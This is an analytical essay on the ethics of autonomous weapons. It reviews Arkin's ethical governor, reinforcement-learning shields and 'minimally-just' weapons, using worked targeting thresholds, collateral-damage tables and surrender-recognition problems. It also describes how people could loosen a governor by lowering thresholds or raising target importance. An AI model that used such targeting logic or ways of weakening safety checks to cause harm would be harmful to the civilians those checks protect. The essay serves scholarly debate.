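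MacIntosh (2014) explains in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* why this division might be acceptable. Societies already divide moral labour. Legislators make the laws, police decide whom to arrest, judges decide who is guilty, and a private has fewer responsibilities than a corporal. Since no person has to master all of morality, a robot doesn't have to either. MacIntosh imagines a "moral Turing test", which an agent would pass by reliably acting as a wise and law-abiding person would. The system as a whole has to pass the full test, but each soldier or robot within it only has to pass a version limited to its own job.

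This seems right in principle, and partial specification largely depends on it. But the comparison with a private overstates what the machine can do. A private whose only job is to fire at a truck can still notice the red cross and refuse. Armies rely on this, because people often catch mistakes outside their own jobs. A weapon that can do only its own part can't, so the people around it need to foresee more. If the commander didn't foresee the truck and the surrendering crew, and nobody is watching when the munition reaches them, then nobody has judged the situation. The system fails the test although every part of it did its job. The philosopher Susanne Burri would have officers send such weapons only where they can settle beforehand what makes killing permissible, which is one way to prevent this.

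The human share of the work can also shrink in practice. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that weapons belong to larger systems in which people and software share control, but warns that the software shapes what the people do. One of Bo's examples is Lavender, Israeli software that marks people as potential targets for human approval. A source told the magazine *+972* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. The staff were capable of moral judgement but had almost no opportunity to use it.

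### Acting rightly for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise another objection, which doesn't depend on whether morality can be codified. They argue that even if a machine followed a correct moral code and made every decision as well as the best human could, it would not be acting for the right reasons, because it would not be acting for reasons at all. On their view, an agent needs attitudes such as beliefs and desires to act for a reason, and software has none.

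Purves and colleagues argue from two imagined soldiers, whom Madock (2024) describes in *Robot warfare*. The racist soldier fights in a just war and obeys the law, but he kills out of hatred for the enemy. Purves and colleagues expect us to find it wrong to send him. Since his conduct is lawful, the trouble must lie in his reasons. The sociopathic soldier doesn't hate anyone, but killing leaves him unmoved, and he cannot respond to the moral reasons for or against it. If it is wrong to send him too, then it is wrong to send a machine that cannot respond to those reasons either. Armies recruit some sociopaths by accident, which Purves and colleagues regard as a regrettable consequence of having an army. They think that deploying autonomous weapons would be more like a policy of recruiting sociopaths in large numbers.

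Another explanation for our unease about these soldiers is that we don't trust them to follow the rules. A man who hates the enemy, or who feels nothing when he kills, seems likely to break the rules as soon as nobody is watching, and it is hard to stop expecting this even when the story stipulates that he behaves perfectly. If this is what troubles us, we should make sure that machines are reliable, and their lack of reasons doesn't matter in itself.

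Some replies compare the machine with real soldiers. Arandjelović doubts that professional soldiers often kill for the right reasons, because few understand the morality of their war and most have left the choice of whom to fight to an institution with a poor moral record. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, accepts that regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons but points out that nobody can guarantee it. Young would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason, and thinks that reasons alone favour human troops only if we imagine ideal troops. This ranks having no reason above risking a bad one. Someone who thinks that each person killed is owed a killer who understands what is at stake could reverse the ranking.

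Others argue that machines can have reasons. For Arandjelović, a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and it doesn't matter whether that knowledge is stored in connections between brain cells or in the weights of an artificial network. Madock says in a footnote that machines will have reasons for what they do, but that these won't be human-like and will be hard for people to determine. Machines do have reasons if a reason is whatever explains an action, but Purves and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean a fact that the agent takes to count in favour of acting. A thermostat represents the temperature and acts on it, but few would say that it sees the cold as a reason to turn on the heating.

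Madock's main reply is a thought experiment in which countries agree to settle a war by machines alone, in an area with no civilians, and to accept the result as duellists would. Nobody is hurt. The machines still can't act for the right reasons, so the objection would forbid this war, although it is plainly better than one in which people die. Madock concludes that the objection has picked out the wrong feature of autonomous weapons, and that death and suffering are what make war wrong. This reply doesn't quite work, because Purves and colleagues object to machines "making decisions about life and death", and no machine in Madock's war makes such decisions. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) also judges the argument unsound.

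Purves and colleagues claim that there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They explicitly say they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition, although Madock and Simpson both treat the objection as a verdict that deploying such weapons is impermissible. Purves and colleagues apply their view to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would be open to their objection because it would choose whom to kill. They accept that it would be a moral improvement in one respect, because it would spare civilians.

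Given this concession, the objection amounts to a drawback of unknown size. No specification can remove that drawback, because even a machine that behaved perfectly would have it. For the same reason, the objection cannot show that a partly specified weapon will exceed its limits.

### Do such weapons decide anything?

All of this assumes that an autonomous weapon makes decisions, which Heller, an international lawyer, denies. Heller argues that critics who insist machines are nothing like people still treat them as if they decided like people. In Heller's view, the weapon carries out targeting rules that humans gave it, and when it kills, the humans who determined what it would target have decided to kill.

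Heller also discusses a subtler worry from the ICRC. Someone who activates such a weapon specifies a type of vehicle, an area and a period of time, and so arguably doesn't form an intention about each particular attack. Heller answers that armed forces have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, pursues any submarine within range when a helicopter fires it at a sonar contact. CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, recognised Soviet submarines by their sound and released a torpedo at any that came close enough. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot at a suspected position to make a hidden enemy move or shoot back.

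Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They accept that machines don't decide as humans do, but they are concerned that a machine now fills a role that used to depend on human judgement, and they think this change needs scrutiny whatever we call what the machine does. They reject the comparison with CAPTOR and the Mark 46 because the systems that worry critics would identify targets by much broader criteria and with far more autonomy. On reconnaissance by fire, they argue that soldiers who don't know whom they are shooting at still understand what it means to kill someone.

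The disagreement about the word "decide" is smaller than it looks. Both sides accept that people codify a procedure, that the machine picks out the object by applying it, and that nobody knows beforehand which object it will be. Heller attributes the machine's selections to the people because the procedure is theirs. How convincing this is depends on the procedure. Whoever laid a CAPTOR mine meant it to sink any Soviet submarine that came within range, and it would be odd to say that they didn't intend the result. Heller's example of a general targeting rule is to fire if a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent. In a crowded city, that rule could select things its users would have refused to attack if asked.

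A more substantial dispute is whether the law of war requires human judgement. Bo argues that asking if machines can comply better than humans wrongly equates an algorithm's output with judgement. For Bo, distinction and proportionality require people to evaluate a context, which is more than recognising and classifying objects. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responds that critics assert this without explaining why compliance always needs such judgement. Heller thinks much of the law has a "machine logic" of simple alternatives based on visible behaviour. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. The rules take this form so that frightened and tired people can follow them. Heller accepts that some cases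 need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

The crew beside the armoured vehicle is a hard case for this view. A classifier can detect their raised arms but not what they mean by the gesture, and a human watching through a drone's camera might also have to guess. A designer could avoid the guess with a rule that treats all raised arms as surrender. The rule would spare some lawful targets and an enemy could exploit it, but it would replace a judgement about intentions with something a sensor can check. A similar substitute for proportionality is much harder to find, because excessive harm has no visible sign.

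Heller would permit an autonomous weapon only in combat situations where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. Weapons might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Bo questions whether anyone can make the comparison, given the lack of statistics on human targeting errors. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people make decisions under stress, and that extensive figures exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. But those figures measure how often soldiers miss, and are little help in estimating how often they aim at the wrong person.

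## How does a separate check on lethal action work?

If a weapon can stay within moral limits without making moral judgements, its designers can put those limits in a single component that checks each proposed attack just before the weapon fires, rather than building them into every part of its software. The best-known design is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built as a prototype in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally regard it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The US Army Research Office supported the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*.

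The name comes from the device that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it running within safe bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls the weapon and the hardware that carries out its commands. The controlling software proposes a response, ρ, such as firing a missile at a convoy. The governor then does one of two things:

G(ρ) = the null response, if ρ is in the set of unethical lethal responses

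G(ρ) = ρ, otherwise

The null response means that the weapon doesn't fire. In the prototype, the aircraft continues its mission. The governor also reports the constraint that blocked the attack to the planning software and the human operator, so that they can look for another course of action. Which responses count as unethical depends entirely on the constraints that people load into the governor, not on the formula.

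### Constraints and evidence

In the prototype, each constraint is a record with seven fields. It gives the constraint's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active on this mission, a short description, a full description, a classification such as "proportionality" that determines the order of the checks, and a logical form. The descriptions are in plain English for the operator's benefit. The logical form is the condition that the software evaluates. For the rule that protects cultural property, it is:

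TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the translated condition blocks an attack on any identified target near such property. This makes the condition stricter than the law in one respect, though someone still has to decide how near is too near and what counts as a landmark.

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which applies on every mission, and the design requires two people to authorise any change to it. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

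The check gets its facts from sensor data, which the perception software turns into a pair (p, λ) for each object, where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the certainty of the classification. Before the mission, people set a confidence threshold τ for each class, because mistakes about some classes do more harm than mistakes about others. The munition could require a certainty of 0.95 before it treats something as an armoured vehicle but only 0.2 before it treats people as surrendering. The lower threshold would avoid the problem with a single high one, which could stop the munition from recognising that the crew with raised arms are surrendering.

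The governor turns all this, together with maps and outside intelligence, into true-or-false statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them on an evidence blackboard, a shared store that the reasoning software reads. Each time the controller proposes a response, the governor recomputes the evidence and rechecks the constraints.

### From proposal to release

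The procedure starts only if people have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. The governor then takes four steps.

1. It checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated, meaning that λ reaches τ. If not, the weapon holds fire, though it may manoeuvre to get a better look.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. All of them must be false, and a single true one blocks the attack. If the reason is that a target has surrendered or been wounded, the system notifies friendly forces to take prisoners.
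3. It evaluates the obligations. At least one must be true, or the weapon holds fire and continues its mission.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage within an acceptable level. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

An "obligation" here is a rule of engagement that requires lethal force against a certain kind of target, so it isn't enough for an attack to be lawful. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes this as making sure that a positive constraint from a human commander is present before any attack.

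The software starts with the most effective weapon for the target. It goes through the positions from which that weapon could destroy the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated "carnage", the total of casualties and damage to buildings. It then compares this estimate with a table of acceptable harm. A target of importance 1 justifies no collateral damage, importance 2 a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. If the harm is too great for the target's importance, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again.

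The entries in this table are hypothetical, but the table matters because it replaces the judgement about whether harm is excessive. The machine estimates the harm, and people have decided beforehand how much is acceptable. At importance 5, the table permits every level of damage. The search also stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, without checking whether a smaller weapon would also work and cause less harm. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible steps to keep civilian harm low, although a programmer could fix this by having the search compare all the weapons.

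### The munition at 0.93 and 0.97

Suppose the loitering munition carries such a governor, with a threshold of 0.95 for armoured vehicles. It classifies a target as an armoured vehicle with a certainty of 0.93. The governor blocks the attack at the first step, before checking the truck and the crew. The munition circles, gets a clearer view and raises the figure to 0.96. If it recognises the red cross, and a prohibition covers medical vehicles, the governor forbids every dive that would catch the truck in the blast. The munition has only one warhead, so it can't switch to a smaller weapon, and it holds fire unless a different angle would spare the truck.

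An hour later the munition detects a tracked excavator on a building site and classifies it as an armoured vehicle with a certainty of 0.97. The governor posts "target discriminated" on the blackboard. The excavator is inside the marked area, no hospital or landmark is near, and the orders require attacks on armoured vehicles. Every check passes, and the munition destroys the excavator. The remaining 0.03 of doubt has no effect after the first step, because the later steps treat "target discriminated" as either true or false.

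Raising the threshold to 0.98 would have saved the excavator, but it would also have prevented strikes on real armoured vehicles that scored 0.97. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A commander also can't tell from the threshold what share of strikes will be correct, because that depends on what is in the area. If an area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 990 civilian ones, and 9 of the armoured vehicles and 1 in 100 of the civilian ones score above 0.95, about 19 vehicles pass the check. About 10 of those are civilian. With the same classifier and threshold, very few strikes would be mistaken in a desert that contained only tanks.

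### What the simulations showed

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated aircraft with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs flew along a fixed path and could attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, the controlling software proposed attacking every enemy it had identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

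In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. The prohibition did not cover funerals, so it would not have protected the soldiers if they had gathered in an open field.

In the other scenario, the convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and an obligation required one. The software then tried release positions for a 500-pound bomb. It rejected one that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table permitted those possible deaths because the convoy's importance was 2. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm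 civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm civilians within 20 feet.

These runs are good evidence that the software applies its rules as written and can report why it refused. But the scenarios supplied the necessary information about the target up front, as Dennis and Fisher point out, so the runs provide little evidence about how often a governed weapon would attack the wrong people.

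### What the check leaves unspecified

The governor specifies the test that an attack must pass, but not how the munition selects attacks to propose. Two munitions with identical governors could act very differently if one proposed an attack on everything it recognised and the other waited for isolated targets, even though both governors would apply the same test to each proposal. The governor also can't suggest that the munition wait ten minutes for the truck to leave. Dennis and Fisher call this a lack of proactivity, and find that most of the ethical reasoning systems they survey can only veto or rank what other software suggests.

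Other parts of Arkin's full design address some of this. As Arkin explained to Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, one component puts ethical constraints on the individual behaviours that generate proposals, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor. Another, the ethical adaptor, uses a model of guilt. If a strike does more damage than the software predicted, the robot becomes less likely to release that weapon again in similar circumstances, and eventually it stops attacking altogether. This adjustment can only make the robot more restrained. Arkin left out other learning in the field because he feared the robot would begin to generalise about what counts as a target.

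A responsibility advisor handles human overrides. According to Communications of the ACM, an operator can stop an attack with something like a big red button. An operator can also insist on an attack that the robot has refused, but then the system explains its refusal, requires two people to sign off and sends a message to military lawyers for later review. Letting people overrule the governor is sensible if the software has mistaken a tank for a bus, but it would also let two determined people carry out an unlawful strike.

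### Accuracy and relevance

The most serious technical objection, which Arkin's group acknowledged from the start, is that the design assumes the weapon can tell targets from non-targets accurately and that its confidence estimates are reliable. Arkin's article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists better discrimination, especially between combatants and noncombatants, among the "daunting problems remaining". As the excavator example shows, a governor can't correct a misidentification made with high confidence.

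In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Arkin partly blames the human tendency to fit new information to an expected story, which he expects robots need not share. Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, puts more of the blame on the software. The ship's system had reused a tracking label from a fighter that was landing, so the climbing airliner seemed to be a descending attacker. A governor that accepted the label would have allowed the attack, but one that checked the aircraft's altitude independently might have prevented it.

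Fleischman concludes that the whole project is impossible, because a formal system of moral reasoning needs a complete description of the situation and combat changes too fast to provide one. This argument is convincing against a machine that is supposed to reach the right answer everywhere, but less so against a governor that holds fire when its information is poor, since holding fire doesn't require a complete description. However, the software may not detect that information is missing.

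Klincewicz objects that the governor determines which consequences matter by "a bit of magic", without a solution to the frame problem. A defender could reply that simple conditional rules are enough and that such weapons need better computer vision instead. Klincewicz finds this too optimistic, because discriminating a target or assessing military necessity means searching a very large and poorly defined space of possibilities.

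In the prototype, though, the people who wrote the constraints decided what is relevant, and the software only has to establish whether the constraints' conditions hold. This keeps it from deliberating forever like Dennett's robot, but it also means the software can't take account of anything its designers didn't list, such as a funeral in a field. Arkin told Weng that a human being also assigns military necessity to each target. The objection is therefore weaker when a commander has identified a column of tanks in advance than when a patrol is moving through a town, where the importance of each target depends on events after launch.

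### Does the governor deserve to be called ethical?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the name "governor" is misleading, because Arkin's governor involves a conflict of interest that Watt's did not. The owner of a steam engine does not want it to tear itself apart, so the governor serves the owner's interests. But an army may want to make exactly the attack that its governor would block. Matthias also objects to treating ethics as the correction of deviations from a reference action, because this leaves out conscience and dissent, and he says that the design mixes up laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

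Matthias gave an example of this confusion to Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Arkin's book quotes rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects, and another makes an enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as including airliners, and concludes that contradictory rules can't serve as a binding guide to conduct. The algorithm resolves this particular contradiction, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. If the software recognised the aircraft as civilian, the governor would hold fire.

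The clash of interests is harder to answer. Matthias points out that military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and that neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code. Someone can easily loosen the governor's limits without removing it, by switching off a constraint, lowering a threshold or raising a target's importance from 2 to 5. Requiring two people to authorise a change protects against a rogue soldier, but not against an army that wants looser rules. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes an experiment with small humanoid robots that makes the worry more concrete. A very simple change to the logic of a robot built to help another one made it compete with that robot or act aggressively towards it.

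*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers built-in constraints as a way for states to reassure their rivals, and treats the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as a precedent. But a rival would also need to know that the state wasn't building replacements without the constraints.

Matthias's point about dissent is only partly fair. A governed robot does refuse some orders, which many human soldiers have failed to do. But it refuses only under rules that somebody has installed, so it offers no protection when those rules are the problem. "Legal governor" would be a more accurate name, though still an overstatement, since the constraints cover only part of the law.

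### Arkin's replies

Arkin accepts much of this. In the interview with Weng, he says that nobody can capture all of human morality and the whole law of war, and that his group never tried. He wants such weapons used only in narrow situations, like clearing a building or countering snipers, and in high-intensity war between states, not in counter-insurgency. The prototype was a proof of concept that he never intended for the field. Clearing a building is an odd example of an easy case, since civilians may be inside and there is little time to tell them from fighters. High-intensity war between states fits the argument better, at least where the fighting is far from towns.

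Arkin also replies that he doesn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical, only to behave better than soldiers do. A 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office found that about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. A robot feels no anger and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.

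These figures are disturbing, but they don't establish that a governed weapon would do better. The survey counted needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people as mistreatment, so it didn't measure how often troops killed the wrong person. The simulations didn't measure that for the robot either. The point about self-protection is stronger, though a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage because its pilot isn't in danger. In the chapter for UNODA, Arkin estimated that this kind of technology might be used on the battlefield in a decade or two.

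### Shields for learned controllers

The idea of a separate check has spread beyond weapons. Arkin's group adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so the carer may misread the patient's feelings. A small robot intervenes when, for example, one of them starts to shout. Here the governor has to produce an action itself, and its rules come from occupational therapy manuals instead of the law of war.

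The closest relative in current AI research is the shield. Engineers often train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down, so a separate check is attractive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version. Let π(s) be the action that the controller chooses in situation s, and ∇(s) the set of actions that the shield allows there. The shielded controller then follows this rule:

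π∇(s) = π(s), if π(s) is in ∇(s)

π∇(s) = some other action from ∇(s), otherwise

In that implementation, the shield substitutes the allowed action that the controller has learned to value most. Like the governor, a shield interferes only when it must, but it replaces a forbidden action with the next best allowed one, whereas the governor would usually just block it. This could be dangerous in a weapon, because a munition forbidden to strike the nearest vehicle might attack the second nearest instead, unless holding fire ranks above every doubtful attack.

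*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) points out that designers can combine the shield with any learning algorithm, because it sits outside the learning process. The shield can also look further ahead than the governor. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent has to cross a grid with a slippery cliff while avoiding lava. Before training, the software uses a model of the grid to calculate how likely the agent is to end up in the lava, and it then masks the actions that are too risky. The threshold therefore applies to the chance of future harm, not to the certainty of a classification. In a second grid, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary makes the worst possible moves. The agent could then learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid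 capture.

Looking ahead matters because a last-moment check can come too late. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes ethically unacceptable states from which no corrective action can return the system. A munition nearly out of fuel over a crowded street might be in such a state, because it will come down whatever the governor blocks. A shield could have kept it away from the street while it still had fuel. But the shield would need a model of how situations develop, which is easy to supply for a grid but very hard for a battle. If the shield has to learn its model from experience, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* finds a trade-off between safety and exploration, since the system needs data about actions that the current shield may forbid. A weapon could explore this way only in simulation or on a test range.

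Harm can also build up over many strikes. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a system has departed from acceptable behaviour. Arkin's table has this gap, since forty strikes on targets of importance 2 could each do a low, permitted level of damage and together devastate a neighbourhood. The ethical adaptor might not help, because it reacts when a strike does more damage than predicted, and each of these strikes might go as predicted.

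Other recent filters are designed to make the rules more flexible. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of risk with symbolic rule checks for robot arms. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, goes further by having the agent learn which facts count as reasons. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might push people off the bridge, and others may already be drowning in the river. A "moral judge" corrects the agent after mistakes, and from these corrections it learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and which rules take priority when they conflict.

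Dargasz's design treats prohibitions and duties differently. A shield can enforce the prohibition on pushing people, because blocking the action is enough. The duty to rescue requires the agent to act, so Dargasz trains a separate network for it. This partly makes up for a veto's inability to initiate action. In the first tests, the agent learned the rules from feedback and acted on them, but Dargasz also reports limitations, and the bridge world is extremely simple.

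The agent's conduct is still only as good as the corrections it receives. If it has learned to rank rescue above the ban on pushing, it may knock one person into the river to save another, a choice Dargasz regards as arguably justifiable. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, and the simulation supplied the morally relevant facts, such as whether someone was in the water.

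## Is it enough to specify what a weapon must never attack?

Arkin's ethical governor needs rules for everything that makes an attack permissible, including a table of how much civilian harm each target justifies. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) describe a design that leaves most of this out, which they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target and order the attack as they do now. The weapon then checks the area it is about to hit for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If it detects any that the planners did not expect, it follows a failsafe instruction instead of the order. Otherwise it attacks.

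Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, a machine that reasons about everything it may and may not do. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at one. Unlike MinAI, MaxAI might carry out a morally required attack that its engineers had not foreseen. But they consider building it supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty demands, and perhaps even wrong. They think there is a duty to build MinAI, because it could save lives with existing technology.

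### Why fewer rules might mean fewer errors

They argue mainly that complexity introduces errors. A MaxAI system has to turn values into rules, interpret a wide range of inputs and settle conflicts between interests, and it could make a fatal mistake at any of these steps. MinAI has a few hard-coded constraints, so the software has much less to interpret.

This is only partly convincing, because a weapon must recognise red crosses to follow even a short, hard-coded rule about them. The best object recognisers are neural networks, which Galliott and Scholz themselves call risky in open environments such as conflict zones.

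A better argument for MinAI is that its errors are less dangerous, because it can only stop attacks. If it misses the emblem on an ambulance, the result is the strike that people had already ordered. In *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of the paper, Scholz and Galliott write that MinAI will "never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". But the people in the ambulance are harmed whoever is held to have acted, so the claim is true only if a strike the software fails to stop counts entirely as the humans' action.

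The argument also depends on having a competent human decision to fall back on. Galliott and Scholz expect "normal military targeting processes" to keep the remaining risks under control. A guided missile with MinAI fits this description, but if a person has picked its target, it isn't an autonomous weapon. Designers could install the same software in a loitering munition that finds its own targets. In that case, nobody has put the particular vehicle it finds through the targeting process, so controlling the risks depends more on the short list.

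### What a commander would see

MinAI's usefulness depends on its error rates and on how often weapons encounter something unexpected. Suppose, with invented figures, that an armed force orders 10,000 attacks and that an unexpected protected object is present in 100 of them. The software detects 90 per cent of these objects, but it also wrongly aborts 2 per cent of the attacks where there is nothing to protect.

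| | Weapon aborts | Weapon attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected protected object | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No such object | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The number of strikes on protected objects falls from 100 to 10. The force loses 198 lawful attacks, or about 2.2 for each protected object it spares. Most people would probably accept that trade, and a military that already plans for duds and misses could absorb the loss.

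But a commander sees the 288 aborts rather than this table. If anyone investigates them, only 90, or 31 per cent, turn out to be correct. After a few months, operators would tend to assume that an abort meant another seeker mistake. If they could override the software, many would start doing so by habit, and a force that overrode every abort would be back to 100 wrongful strikes. It would be more sensible to have someone examine the picture after each abort. A loitering munition could circle in the meantime, and 288 pictures in 10,000 attacks is not many, but a missile a few seconds from impact allows no time for this.

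Careful planning lowers the share of aborts that are correct. If better intelligence reduced the unexpected encounters from 100 to 10, the software would make 9 correct aborts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent would be correct. Careful commanders would therefore have more reason than others to think the device was broken. Reducing the false-alarm rate raises the share. At a rate of 0.2 per cent in the original example, there would be about 20 false aborts, and 82 per cent of all aborts would be correct. But if engineers achieved this simply by making the detector harder to trigger, it would miss more ambulances.

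Planners may also become less careful because they trust the software. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), a later chapter, lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of MinAI. On the figures above, if carelessness raised the number of attacks that met a protected object from 100 to 1,000, the software would miss 100 of them, and there would be as many wrongful strikes as there were without MinAI.

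These rates are also averages. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as one simple measure, and the same criticism applies to supporters who do so. A detector that finds 90 per cent of red crosses in clear daylight might find far fewer through smoke.

### Civilians without a symbol

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British non-profit organisation, sets out the legal default that anyone who isn't a combatant is a civilian. A person is legally protected until there is adequate reason to think otherwise. A list of prohibitions like MinAI's reverses this default, because whatever is in the target area is open to attack until the weapon recognises it as protected, and most civilians carry no emblem.

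Galliott and Scholz want AI to prevent cases like the one in which a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, but a list of things a weapon must never attack wouldn't cover this case. The train has no red cross, it isn't a hospital or a church, and the passengers aren't surrendering. The bridge may well be a lawful target, so the issue is proportionality, or whether the deaths would be excessive. MinAI leaves that judgment to the people who ordered the strike, who made it believing the bridge was empty.

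Designers could add passenger trains to the list, then buses, then any vehicle that might hold a family. Each addition would save some people, but it would also give the weapon another thing to recognise and another source of false alarms. If the list included any unarmed person, the weapon would be almost useless in a town. If it included only civilians, the weapon would have to tell them from fighters, a judgement the short list was supposed to avoid.

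### Recognising surrender

Surrender is on the list, but it is much harder to recognise than a painted cross. Sparrow (2015) explains in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that even if a weapon can tell a tank from a car, recognising surrender also requires it to perceive what people are doing, for instance that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so in Sparrow's view recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's power. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and to make it so clear that failing to notice would be unreasonable. The weapon would also have to tell a real surrender from a feigned one, since soldiers may pretend to give up and then open fire.

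Some surrenders are easier to recognise. According to Sparrow, a tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and gets on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. If the armoured vehicle beside the red-cross truck has its turret turned backwards, the munition can check a large, rigid object as well as the crew's raised arms. Submarines surface and fly a white flag, and warships use flags and lights that machines can read fairly well. Air-to-air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender, so there is nothing to recognise. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in a city or jungle.

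MinAI also has an easier task than the one Sparrow describes. Galliott and Scholz require it only to recognise "signs of surrender" ("basic" signs in the conference paper). A rule that treats all raised arms as surrender might be enough for that, but enemies could exploit it. Sparrow warns that troops could signal surrender whenever such a weapon appeared and resume fighting once it had left. This may be legitimate, because a loitering munition can't take prisoners, and Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to one with no enemy troops nearby would be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Armies might then distrust every surrender to a machine, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

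An electronic surrender beacon on an agreed frequency would be easier to detect, and Galliott and Scholz include beacons among their signs. Sparrow thinks ships, aircraft and armoured units could plausibly carry them, but finds it "wildly implausible" that irregular militias would equip all their members. Machines would still need to recognise gestures unless beacons became the only valid way to surrender to them, in which case a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine. The 2020 chapter also lists denying surrender technology to combatants as a possible consequence of MinAI.

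The longer a weapon operates on its own, the more reliably it must recognise surrender. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy, but Sparrow doesn't blame the person who fired when the ship was still a lawful target. MinAI would be a pure improvement for such a weapon on a "tight leash", because even a detector that caught half of all surrenders would save lives. A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for hours, and no human has checked whether its target has surrendered. Sparrow argues that sending out such a weapon when it can't reliably recognise surrender may breach the duty to take precautions, and may come close to an order to give no quarter. Long-leash weapons therefore need the most reliable detectors, although surrender is also hardest for them to detect.

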